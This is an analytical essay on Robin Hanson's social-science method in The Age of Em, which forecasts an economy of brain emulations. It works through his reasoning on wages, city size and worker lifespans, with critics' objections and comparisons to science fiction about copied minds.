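# Using Social Science to Describe Future AI Societies in Detail

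## Predicting a future society with today's social science

Some writers on the future take one new technology as their focal assumption, then use established economics, sociology, psychology and history to work out the rest of the society that would live with it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has taken this method further than anyone else. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by computer copies of human brains, including its wages, cooling pipes, law courts and marriages.

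Hanson took up the work because almost nobody was asking how a specific, imaginable machine would change working life. Engineers and the more careful science fiction authors think hard about starships, space colonies and very small machines, and they often get the physics about right. But few of them know much social science, so the societies they imagine around these machines rest on amateur guesses about prices, wages and trade. Economists know how prices and wages behave, but when they look more than a few years ahead, they discuss aggregate growth instead of particular technologies and assume the economy will keep working much as it does now.

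There were a few exceptions, including an argument about time machines that Hanson collected. If people could travel into the past, they could deposit money there and collect the interest today, and they would keep doing so until interest rates fell to zero. Interest rates are above zero, so nobody has a time machine or ever will. The argument applies a textbook economic principle, that people take a free profit until it disappears, to a premise from science fiction.

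In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), a review of Hanson's book, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute observed that many people who write about brain emulation trained in physical science, computer science or philosophy. He called the book's turn to social science a welcome change.

### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Hanson called this an "upload" in earlier writing. To make one, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of them on a computer. If the model received the signals that eyes and ears normally send, it should return the signals that the original brain would have sent to the mouth and hands.

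In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares making an em to moving old software to a new computer. Suppose a firm has a useful program that runs only on an obsolete machine. The firm could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or it could write an emulator, software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged, without needing to understand it. Making an em applies the second method to a brain. The builders need to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how billions of cells together produce a plan or a joke.

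That separates ems from the other routes to machine intelligence. Programmers who design an AI from scratch have to work out what intelligence requires. A trained AI system, such as a large language model, gets its abilities from machine learning on large amounts of data, not from a copied brain. The difference is easy to miss when a trained system imitates a person well. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation, since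 it matches the outputs without the inner causes, and reserve "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons.

Ems appeal to social scientists because they would still be people psychologically. They would inherit human desires and habits along with the brain's wiring, including desires that no longer served any purpose. Hanson also assumes that brains would remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. So evidence about how humans bargain, compete and form friendships might apply to ems. Hanson mostly leaves aside whether an em would feel anything. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) remarks only that an em would have to act as if it had feelings, so many people would believe that it did.

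### The three technologies

Ems require cheap and fast computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. None of these is good enough yet. Hanson told Horgan that all three will probably be good enough within about a century.

Scanning has made the most visible progress. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete synapse-level wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In mammals, researchers had densely mapped only small pieces of brain. The largest from a mouse was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest from a human was also about a cubic millimetre,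 and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Cell models are harder to judge, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they act on each other, and most existing diagrams include little of the molecular information that would help. The natural remedy is to record activity in a living brain and fit the model to the recording. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The best efforts reach about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm.

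Computers look closest to ready, at least in raw speed. Research groups have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, though with very simplified neurons. Memory and the links between processors now limit this work more than processing power does. Storing the scan of one human brain would take two to three trillion gigabytes. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the first emulations of a fruit fly or a fish larva could arrive within years, while emulating a human brain would require an enormous investment.

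In Hanson's analysis, people would see the em economy coming if computers or scans were the last technology needed, but the change would surprise them if cell models came last.

### Why copying, speed and bodies matter

An em has human abilities and habits, but its large effects on the economy come from three things that software can do and people cannot.

Copying matters most. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and educate, while a copied em starts its first day with every skill and memory of the original. Labour has always been the slow-growing part of the economy, but in the 1994 essay Hanson pointed out that the number of workers could then grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them, provided someone paid the factories. One em could spend years learning a trade and a million copies could then practise it, so the cost of the training would fall on the first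 copy, as the cost of writing a program falls on the first sale. Competition among so many identical workers also pushes pay towards a subsistence wage, which only just covers a worker's upkeep. For an em, that is mainly the rent of its hardware.

An em can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, an hour of thought costs about the same whether the em takes an hour or a few seconds, and employers can run ems faster wherever delay is expensive. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast for this reason. An old em can retire cheaply by running very slowly.

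Faster minds would notice communication delays over shorter distances, however. A "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human. If a human takes about a tenth of a second to react, a kilo-em takes a ten-thousandth, in which time light travels 30 kilometres, enough for a round trip between points 15 kilometres apart. Two kilo-ems further apart than that would notice a lag in conversation. Hanson uses this limit in arguing that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities.

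Ems would also not need bodies for much valuable work, since they could read, talk, calculate and make decisions in a virtual office. An em would need no food, and it could commute or emigrate over a data cable and keep backups in case of accident. Ems who had to handle physical objects could have bodies to match their speed. In an example from the 1994 essay, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, roughly 260 times shorter than a person, would move about 260 times faster, house a brain that kept pace with it and use about 16 watts. Early ems would probably have clumsy bodies or none, so Hanson concluded that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'.

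### From a magazine essay to a book

*If Uploads Come First*, published in 1994 in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, outlines much of the later book. Hanson supposes that AI proves so hard to design that people learn to copy brains first. From this he derives a population explosion among uploads, falling wages, and a labour market in which copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. He also advises readers, chiefly to own shares and property and not rely on a salary.

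Two papers that followed in 1998 supplied the growth economics. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* takes a standard textbook model, in which output depends on labour, capital and technology, and counts both human workers and machines able to replace them as labour. With what Hanson considered conservative numbers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year without such machines, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year with them, doubling every 18 months. The model does not depend on where the machines come from, and Hanson (1998) called them "uploads or AIs" when announcing the work to a mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The book's picture of daily life, however, depends on the workers being copies of humans.

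In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three long periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each far faster than the one before. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles about every two weeks.

The book came out in hardback on 1 June 2016. A revised paperback followed on 5 June 2018 with four new sections, 18 percent more text and 42 percent more citations. Baum judged it by far the most detailed description of an em world available, and suggested treating it as an encyclopedia of one scenario, because readers can get bogged down if they read it straight through.

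In the world it describes, ems live in a few hot, crowded cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space, and they work and relax in beautiful virtual reality. Most work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Most are copies of the thousand or so most productive humans, and all the copies of one person form a clan, which its members trust more than people today trust their families. Many ems are spurs, copies made for one short task and then ended or retired. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era may last only a calendar year or two. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages, but those who own part of the em economy live comfortably at its edges, as retired people do now.

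### What Hanson claims for the method

Hanson reached this picture using regularities, behavioural parameters and equilibria. A regularity is a pattern that researchers have found repeatedly, such as shops selling more umbrellas when they cut the price. Forecasters can use regularities to predict which way things will move, but to predict how far, they need behavioural parameters. These are measured quantities that describe how people act, such as how many hours a week they work. Hanson estimates that ems would work perhaps 12 hours in each day as they experience it. An equilibrium is a state that nobody has a reason to leave, given what everyone else is doing. Supermarket queues tend towards one, because shoppers join the shortest line until all the lines are about the same length.

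A baseline scenario is a single detailed picture of what to expect if nobody makes a special effort to change the outcome, and it serves as a reference point for variations. For example, a family might draw up next year's budget by assuming that everyone keeps the same job and the same flat, then work out what a new baby would change. Hanson's baseline usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In a passage reproduced on the economics site Econlib, the book defends this approach by arguing that it is hard to say anything useful about which way to push the future without some idea of where it will go if nobody pushes it.

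Hanson's book argues that if ems arrive, standard theories can already describe the result in a good deal of detail, though it does not claim that ems are certain to arrive. Hanson told Horgan that any scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves a book, that ems meet this standard, and that other writers should write such books about other technologies. Betting markets could then estimate which technologies are likely to arrive, and when.

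Critics have disputed the promise on several grounds. In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but found Hanson's reasoning not very rigorous. He later argued, in a reply Hanson posted in *My Questions For Bryan*, that everything depends on which people get emulated and that no simple standard theory settles this. A critic of an early draft blamed some of its proposals on Hanson's libertarian politics (*Is Social Science Extremist?*). Baum found some extrapolations strained, including a claim about em cities based on a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum also doubted that ems would let humans keep their wealth.

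These complaints rest on a more general doubt about whether patterns measured in human societies would hold at all among minds that can copy themselves. *Caplan on Age of Em* records that most readers found the book too weird, while a minority of technology enthusiasts thought it not weird enough because they expected AI built by other means to arrive first. Hanson had assumed that such AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appeared, but trained AI systems are now far ahead of brain emulation.

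## How the method goes from one technology to a whole society

Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he studies the future much as a historian studies the past, but with fewer details. A historian of a medieval town may have some tax rolls, a few graves and part of a wall, and must fill the gaps with theories about how towns work. Hanson starts with a set of assumptions instead of documents, and must use theory to fill in nearly everything else.

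### The procedure

Hanson begins with one big assumption, which in *The Age of Em* is the arrival of cheap ems, and keeps everything else as ordinary as possible. He told Fitch that anyone who builds so large a picture alone risks losing touch with reality, because nobody else has checked the parts. So he chooses an assumption already familiar from science fiction, and for the rest he relies on results that most specialists in a field accept. He also describes the em economy mainly after it has settled down, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than the upheaval before it.

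Hanson then works through the academic fields in order, which the book's *Introduction* gives as physics and electrical engineering, then economics and business, then sociology and psychology. This order lets him use results from the earlier fields in the later ones. He uses engineering to work out the cost of running an em, economics to predict a wage close to that cost, and sociology to predict how people on such a wage will feel about work, religion and authority. He takes only the most basic results from each field, but the number of fields he uses is unusual.

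When Hanson needs a number, he chooses either the value he thinks most likely or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. For example, he considers that the em economy might double every month, week or day, then uses a month for the rest of the book. He compares this kind of simplification to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, where there is at least some light.

When there is no good theory to apply, Hanson assumes that present habits continue in their most obvious form. For example, nobody fully understands why people swear, but they do, so he assumes ems will too. He also expects em teams pushed to their limits to swear more, as workers under stress do now.

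Assuming competitive markets with little regulation keeps the analysis simple, but Hanson also thinks competition is likely to last. He told Wright, who hosts *The Not Unreasonable Podcast*, that competition is one of the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds. Governments could limit the copying of ems only with strong global coordination and close surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage.

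The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, doubts that a lightly governed world would stay that way. Ems would care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which rivals cannot easily divide. That makes war more likely, and war tends to produce central authorities that can coerce. Hanson would then need a theory of the state, but the book's longest discussion of em wars is two and a half pages.

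The forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. For example, ems who run a thousand times faster than humans cannot chat easily across a continent. But Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to derive another, so readers can reject most of them and keep the rest. They can do this with what he says about swearing, but most chapters depend on a few results, such as near-subsistence wages. Caplan thinks Hanson spent too little time on these foundations, especially on who gets copied. In a post for Econlib (2016), Caplan compared him with imaginary professors given the same task, and ranked him in the 99th percentile or higher for the number of forecasts and the 20th for accuracy.

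Throughout, Hanson tries to work out what will happen before asking what should happen. Economists call the first positive analysis and the second normative analysis. For example, Fitch asked whether employers would breed passive, drone-like ems, much as farmers bred docile animals. Hanson replied that large organisations already reward people who conform, that the trend would plausibly continue, and that he was sorry to say so.

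### From reaction time to city size

The 15-kilometre limit on easy conversation between kilo-ems shows how the method crosses from one field to another. Hanson's argument from human reactions to crowded em cities has six links:

| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A human takes about 0.1 seconds to react | Psychology |
| A mind run a thousand times faster reacts in 0.1 milliseconds | Physics of computing, given the focal assumption |
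| The typical em runs at about that speed | Economics and the author's choice |
| Light travels 30 km in 0.1 milliseconds, so a signal can go 15 km and back | Physics |
| Talk feels natural if the signal returns within one reaction time | Psychology and the author's choice |
| Ems will pay to be within range of one another, so they gather in dense cities | Economics |

The greatest distance for comfortable conversation is the speed of light times the human reaction time, divided by twice the em's speed relative to a human. This is 15,000 kilometres at human speed, enough to talk across most of the planet, but only 15 metres, the length of a large room, at a million times human speed.

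The speed of light is the most certain number in the chain, but it is only an upper limit on how fast signals travel. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, and equipment along the way adds delay. LaValle, in *Latency issues*, reports that a signal to Google and back took about 100 milliseconds on average worldwide in 2012. Light could have reached a server 15,000 kilometres away and returned in that time, and probably few users were that far from one.

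The delay people will tolerate is less certain. CircleID's *Getting Ready for the Metaverse* (2022) gives a limit of 10 to 20 milliseconds for the networks that Meta wanted for full telepresence, in which people far apart feel as if they are in the same room. With that limit, two kilo-ems would have to be within 1.5 to 3 kilometres of each other. But Scientific American notes that video calls work with much longer delays, and that software might hide a delay by predicting what comes next. Fifteen kilometres is a reasonable middle value for ordinary talk, but the true distance could easily be several times smaller or larger.

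The typical speed is partly a choice too, though Hanson gives economic reasons for it. At a thousand times human speed, a career that feels a century long takes about five calendar weeks. An economy that doubles every month would slightly more than double in that time, so the worker's skills would stay useful. At a hundred times human speed, the same career would take a year, with twelve doublings, and the job would probably change beyond recognition. At the faster speed, ems can also meet anyone in their city without noticeable delay, which Hanson counts as another advantage. So his estimate of speed and his picture of cities partly depend on each other.

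The last link, from limits on distance to one huge city, is the weakest. Physics limits how far apart two ems can be and still talk easily, but it doesn't determine how many other ems each wants to talk to. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and many of these teams to socialise mostly among themselves. A team like that could fit in one building, so thousands of scattered buildings would satisfy the limit as well as one huge city would. Hanson's argument for the huge city also requires large gains from being near many other teams, as firms today gain from being near suppliers and customers. Those gains have to outweigh the cost of cooling so much hardware in one place.

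Another writer, Henson, started from the same physics but emphasised the opposite effect. In an article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, he asks how much delay a society can bear before it breaks into smaller units. His example is the Roman Empire, which he thinks broke up partly because its communications failed. The two predictions are compatible, since ems could crowd into cities that then drift apart. But the delay alone does not determine how large those cities would be.

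Baum's complaint about strained evidence concerns this link. Hanson cites a 2014 press article about Amazon's large data centres to support the claim that ems would still gain from gathering in cities. Baum accepts that the data centres are large and that em cities may be large for similar reasons, but points out that the second does not follow from the first. Companies put many computers in one building largely to share power, cooling and fast connections. This is good evidence that em hardware would be densely packed, but it gives little reason to think that millions of ems would want to live near one another.

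Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, has a better argument. In the comments on a post about city size, the post's author said that tightly clustered data centres are cities, and that there is a reason to gather as long as communication costs less over short distances, including the cost of delay. This would apply more strongly to ems than to today's internet users. Meta's customers are spread out, so to reduce delay it called for many more data centres near them. Ems would live inside the data centres, so they could move closer to one another instead. That makes some clustering likely, but its scale remains a guess.

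### From tiredness to the hour-long worker

The second chain runs from research on fatigue to the working life of a spur. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes the passage to show how Hanson habitually makes a surprisingly general claim, backs it with a brief citation, and then draws every consequence he can. In this case, he claims that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, while rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. Hanson concludes that workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Many em tasks would therefore take about an hour, and many spurs would last about that long.

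According to psychology, an hour of work lowers performance by 6 percent, and a six-minute break restores it. To end the day as fresh as they began it, workers must therefore spend one eleventh of it, or about 9 percent, on breaks. This assumes that ems tire and recover as humans do.

The hour is harder to derive, because the rates fix the ratio of work to rest but not the length of either. A minute's rest after every ten minutes of work fits the rates, and so does half an hour's rest after five hours. By the rates alone, shorter stretches are better, because the worker never gets very tired. Stopping and starting must have some drawback that makes ten minutes too short, but Hanson does not give one in the passage.

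That lost time matters even more for a spur, which starts rested, works until it is tired, and then ends or retires instead of taking the break. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon with several operations a day. The employer copies the surgeon after a good night's sleep, lets the copy work until it tires and finishes its current operation, and gives the next operation to a new copy. But each new spur loses some minutes finding its place in the work.

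A simple calculation shows how much a spur's best lifespan depends on its startup time. Suppose a spur lives for *T* minutes and takes the first *m* of them to get started. It loses *m*/*T* of its life to starting up and, on average, about 0.0005 × *T* of its performance to fatigue. The total loss is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2,000 × *m*. If starting takes two minutes, the best lifespan is about 63 minutes, close to Hanson's figure. If it takes 20 minutes, as it might for a lawyer who has to read a file, the best lifespan is 200 minutes. An hour therefore suits quick, self-contained tasks, but jobs that need preparation call for longer spurs.

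Hanson's own descriptions vary in the same way. In the passage on fatigue, spurs last about an hour. In the book's *Introduction*, they do tasks that take several hours, and in his chapter summary, copies start with the working day and end by its close. The step from rest breaks to lifespans is the weakest in this argument, and the figure of an hour is best read as Hanson's choice.

Fatigue also doesn't explain why employers would use spurs. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but skipping breaks saves only about a tenth, so most of the saving must come from skipping sleep and leisure. An em that works 12 hours of each day it experiences also needs hardware for the other 12, so a copy that exists only to work costs half as much per hour of work. This saving would remain even if the fatigue rates were wrong. Little else in the book would change if spurs lasted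 four hours, whereas much of Hanson's account of where and how ems live depends on the gains from gathering in cities.

### Where the author's preferences enter

Consensus science leaves many gaps, and Baum thinks Hanson fills some of them with personal taste. Baum's main examples are prediction markets and combinatorial auctions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price estimates how likely the event is. In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on packages of items. An em firm might offer a high price for a plot of land together with cooling and power, and nothing for any of them alone.

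Baum found that the pages on these two schemes say little about ems and seem meant mainly to promote using the schemes today. Slate Star Codex, which liked the book, called it partly a manifesto. Hanson has worked on the subject for years. His publications include *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) and a history of a failed attempt to use prediction markets in public policy.

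The schemes have some connection to the scenario. Hanson argues that stronger competition would favour more efficient institutions, just as it favours better machines. He also argues that a dense em city would have to quickly allocate space, cooling and power together, which is the kind of problem combinatorial auctions handle well. But these arguments give more support to the general prediction that ems would try new ways of making decisions than to the particular schemes Hanson already favoured. Another economist could follow the same procedure and arrive at different reforms. Even the general prediction depends on competition selecting for efficient institutions.

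Hanson promised to describe the em world before judging it, but his preferences also affect that order. He told Fitch that it was not his job to make anyone like the em world, yet Baum notes that the book proposes subsidies to make that world arrive sooner. Caplan, in his *Reply to Robin*, accuses Hanson of presenting the era in a favourable light, then claiming only to describe it when anyone challenges him. Hanson keeps most of his recommendations for the end. They give readers a reason to check the cheerful details especially carefully, such as the claim that most ems find it good to be an em, but they do not make the earlier predictions wrong.

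### Whether the method treats ems as people

Caplan's most basic objection is that Hanson takes sides in philosophy while claiming to stay out of it. Hanson says in the *Introduction* that most people who discuss ems ask whether they would be conscious, or whether a copy would be the same person, and that he will ask about their society instead. Caplan argues in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, that Hanson then assumes throughout that ems are as human as anyone else. As evidence, Caplan points out that Hanson writes very little about biological humans and tells readers who do not care about their descendants' lives to stop reading. Caplan thinks almost everyone would take "descendants" to mean biological humans, while Hanson means ems. He suggests that a neutral author would have given half the book to each group.

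Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He was applying the human sciences to ems on every page, and replacing "people" each time with a phrase about machines that act like humans would have made the text unreadable. As for emphasis, he said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so equal treatment would have meant a very short book.

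Caplan found the second answer bizarre. On Hanson's own account, ordinary humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. A social scientist could ask how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their religion and politics. According to Caplan, ignoring these questions makes sense only if ems are conscious and therefore matter more because there are so many of them.

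In a passage that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *A Philosophical Bet*, Hanson says that signals between brain cells are almost certainly all that goes on in a person's head. If so, a good enough copy of the signals would leave nothing out. Caplan replies that nobody can see pain through a microscope, so we only infer that other people feel it.

Most of the method's predictions about ems themselves, including the economics of their labour, do not depend on whether ems feel anything. If an em behaves as the original person would, it will tire, bargain and make friends in the same way. One reader of Caplan's post for Econlib (2016) argued that a working emulation would have emotions and an inner voice by definition. Another objected that a machine could reproduce all the activity of a brain without having any sensations.

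Predictions about how humans would treat ems, however, depend on what humans believe. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that people would treat ems worse than they treat most animals, and more like characters in a video game. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change when someone turns out to be a machine. In his 1994 essay, Hanson had expected many people to believe that ems had feelings. The two disagree about human psychology, and television drama is weak evidence for either side. Their disagreement matters most at the start, when humans would still be writing the laws on whether an em can own property, refuse a job or object to being copied.

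Caplan is also right that the choice of subject reflects a judgement about who counts. Hanson compared the reader to a farmer on the eve of the industrial revolution. A farmer who thinks his children are farmers by nature sees only that industry will push them aside, but one who can imagine them in the city wants them to succeed there. Hanson told Fitch he would want his own children to try to become ems. A reader who thinks ems would feel nothing could accept Hanson's account of their wages and cities but would still want a book about the humans instead.

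## How it differs from worldbuilding in science fiction

Hanson took his focal assumption from science fiction, where authors have written about copied minds since the 1950s. Many of them also use a method much like his, called worldbuilding, in which they change one thing about the world, ask what else would change with it, and set a story in the result. In a post for Econlib, Caplan therefore called *The Age of Em* "hard social science fiction", a term he thought the economist Alex Tabarrok had coined. Like writers of ordinary hard science fiction, Hanson tries not to contradict known physics, but he also tries not to contradict known social science.

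The label suits the setting, but the book has no plot or characters. Hanson told Fitch that many science fiction novels spend a third of their length on the setting and the rest on a long chase, and that readers may do better to stop when the chase begins. He was happy to provide only the setting.

Hanson's aim also differs from that of science fiction. According to Scientific American's *Shamans of Small*, science fiction writers answer "What if?" questions with literature, which mixes entertainment and enrichment. Hanson wants answers that would prove true if ems arrived. He complains in the *Introduction* that authors choose the details of future worlds to entertain, and that these details usually make little sense to experts.

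### Why good stories make poor forecasts

John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, listed several conflicts between good storytelling and accurate prediction in an article for the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990). He was writing about nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, but the same conflicts arise with ems.

A story needs tension, and a technology that can do almost anything removes it, so novelists tend to limit who has the technology. In Jeffrey Carver's *From a Changeling Star*, one faction keeps nanotechnology secret and the rest of civilisation carries on as before. Hanson studies what happens once everyone can use a new technology, so the conflict in his book is mostly competition for work, theft and lawsuits. Musgrave complains that Hanson covers em wars too briefly, which suggests that a forecaster can also leave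 out too much conflict.

Most science fiction authors change only a few things about the world because readers need to recognise it. Hanson also changes only a few things, but he does so to let today's theories still apply. His ems have managers and office jobs, and they swear. Some of these similarities to the present come from his method and are weak evidence about the future.

Authors also have to focus on a few people to make them vivid, while Cramer thought a real technological revolution would have thousands of key players. In Leo Frankowski's *Copernick's Rebellion*, two brilliant men fund their own genetic engineering research, give away seeds that grow into fully equipped houses, and bring down the existing economy. Hanson instead writes about the typical worker, team or clan. This works well for wages, which no one person sets in a competitive market, but less well for the start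 of the em era, when a handful of people would decide whom to scan.

Cramer's last conflict is that authors can't write characters much cleverer than themselves. Vernor Vinge expected accelerating technology to reach a climax, which he called the Singularity, within decades. The characters in his *Marooned in Realtime* are in suspended animation when it happens and come out to find everyone else gone. Hanson has the same difficulty, since the limit applies to any human author, whether or not they are writing a story. He assumes that ems stay close to the human range, and he ends his account after a year or two, when he thinks something stranger may follow.

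Cramer considered science fiction writers poor prophets. Many had set stories after a nuclear war that never came, and as far as he knew none had predicted AIDS, the fall of the iron curtain, junk bonds or the supernova of 1987. Hanson quoted this list on Overcoming Bias and said he would love to see a more detailed analysis. The list is weak evidence that storytelling was to blame, because nobody could have predicted the supernova, and an author who writes about the aftermath of a nuclear war may be trying to prevent one. A better test would compare novelists with forecasters who wrote about the same subjects at the same time.

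### Near and far thinking

Hanson's own explanation draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory of how distance changes the way people picture events. According to Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal*, the further off an event is, the more people represent it by a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence. Someone who plans to move house next year thinks of a garden and a fresh start, but a week before the move thinks about boxes and parking for the van. Hanson calls these far and near thinking. LessWrong's *Near far thinking* adds that far thinking goes with confident predictions and polarised judgements, which may be why so many descriptions of an em world resemble heaven or hell.

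In Overcoming Bias' *Near Far In Science Fiction*, Hanson argues that audiences judge characters' daily lives and the grand history around them by different standards. They think about the daily lives in near mode (concretely), so authors have to make these convincing. They think about the history in far mode (abstractly) and rarely check whether it makes sense. Hanson warns readers about this "detached detail" because believable characters do not make the history any more plausible.

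Hanson's example is a *Star Trek* film with crowded shipyards alone in open farmland. Firms gain from being near one another, so a yard that size should have a city around it. A reader replied that people in *Star Trek* can travel almost instantly, so someone could live in Bangalore and commute to Des Moines. The reader applied Hanson's method more carefully than Hanson did, because near-instant travel removes most of the disadvantage of distance, and with it the reason for firms to cluster.

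Hanson's remedy is to describe the distant society in near mode, covering every side of it as an economic historian would, so his book reads more like a history text or a business casebook than a novel. For example, he explains that em firms would finish more large projects on time because managers could speed up the workers in any section that fell behind. The *Introduction* opens with his remark that people in the future will find their world "mundane and morally ambiguous", as people do now.

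The warning about detached detail also applies to this style. A reader who can picture the cooling pipes and the late project may find the whole em world more believable, even though neither detail supports the forecast of low wages.

The psychology is also less settled than Hanson's use of it suggests. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues set out to repeat two of the theory's early experiments in several laboratories, and to test two other kinds of distance, in *A Registered Report of Four Tests of Construal Level Theory*. Even if the basic effect is sound, extending it to how audiences judge a fictional history is Hanson's own conjecture.

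### Who controls a copied mind?

Novelists and Hanson answer this question very differently. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy may start with a hardware loan, which it repays from its wages.

In the book, most ems remember agreeing to their purpose before they were made, so they feel grateful to exist. They fear mind theft most, because a thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Hanson suggests that ems might protect themselves with artificial skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in. Slavery in his world is a marginal crime in an economy where most ems work willingly.

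In Hannu Rajaniemi's trilogy, which begins with *The Quantum Thief* (2010), slavery is more central to the economy. SelfAwarePatterns' *A darker vision of the post singularity* (2015) describes the Sobornost, the strongest power in the inner solar system, as a group of collectives with billions of minds called gogols. A Strange Horizons review of the second novel explains that the Sobornost's rulers split themselves into armies of millions of copies. They also run a prison where, according to *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi* (2010), inmates in glass cells endlessly fight copies of themselves.

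Gwern's *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* traces this slavery to a choice of technology. The Sobornost want to preserve every mind forever, so they use only machines that allow perfect copying, and whoever runs a copy controls it. Their rivals, the zoku, tie each person's identity to quantum states that nobody can copy, which lets them tell an original from a forgery. But the jewels that hold these states gradually make their owners want what the group wants.

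The political scientist Henry Farrell compared the two worlds in Washington Monthly. He thinks Hanson sees the future as an economist would, with markets first and hierarchy either serving them or pushed aside. In Rajaniemi's world, the techniques that create copied minds can also reshape and break them, and the result is "vast and distributed hierarchies of exploitation". Farrell also found Hanson inconsistent about whether ems are free. Sometimes ems can tell that they are enslaved and refuse to cooperate, and sometimes whether they are enslaved seems to make little difference to the forecast.

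This disagreement is partly about engineering. Hanson assumes people can make only small changes to an em's mind, while Rajaniemi's rulers can change a great deal. But in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an owner has enormous power over a mind he can't redesign.

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) opens in 2045, when a man named Paul Durham wakes as the fifth copy of himself. The first four copies all chose to shut down within fifteen subjective minutes. The original Durham reran them hundreds of times with different surroundings, looking for something that would make them stay. Nothing worked, so he disabled the fifth copy's shutdown command. This copy remembers freely agreeing to the experiment, and he is furious. He had been able to agree only because he knew that one version of him would remain safely outside.

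Hanson had considered something similar in the 1994 essay. An experimenter could repeatedly restart a mind from the same point, using drugs or even torture, until its values changed. He expected someone to do this if it worked, but thought employers would rarely need to, because people already vary so much. That is a good reply to Egan's prologue. Every young and healthy person copied in the novel has asked to be shut down, but employers would not keep copying people like Durham. They would need only a few volunteers who liked the life, and could copy them millions of times.

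It is a weaker reply to Farrell. Hanson argued in 1994 that treating ems as property would be unwise, partly because sharply segregated groups, including slaves, have often rebelled. But slaves could rebel because their owners could not pause them or restore them from a backup made before they became angry. The owner of an em could do both, so this historical pattern may not hold for ems.

The subsistence wage helps Hanson's case somewhat, because it would make slavery less profitable than it was on plantations. If a free em earns little more than its hardware rent, enslaving it saves an owner only the cost of its leisure and whatever small surplus it would have kept. This may also be why Hanson thinks many of his forecasts hold whether or not ems are free, although the difference would matter a great deal to the ems.

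Computing is also more expensive in Egan's world than in Hanson's. Egan's copies run seventeen times slower than people, whereas Hanson's ems can run a thousand times faster. Strata of the World (2018) describes the economy that results in Egan's world. Trust funds keep the richest copies on private computers, while the poor live in virtual slums, buy computing power when it is cheapest, and run too slowly to earn new income. Most copies are therefore more like pensioners than workers. Ordinary economics fits this world as well as it fits Hanson's.

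### Farrell's claim that the two converge

Farrell doubts that social science can predict particular futures, and argues that if it can't, little separates Hanson from a good science fiction writer. Hanson wants to predict and the novelist wants to write a story within certain limits, but both think systematically about the social, economic and political consequences of a trend. Both also give readers a better sense of the range of possible futures, which is what Farrell valued in *The Age of Em*.

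One way to test the argument is to ask what evidence could show each side to be wrong.

| Claim | Source | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed | Hanson | Engineers' measurements of large brain models |
| Groups that live and trade together seldom revolt against each other | Hanson | Historical records of revolts |
| Most ems are glad to exist | Hanson | What the first ems say |
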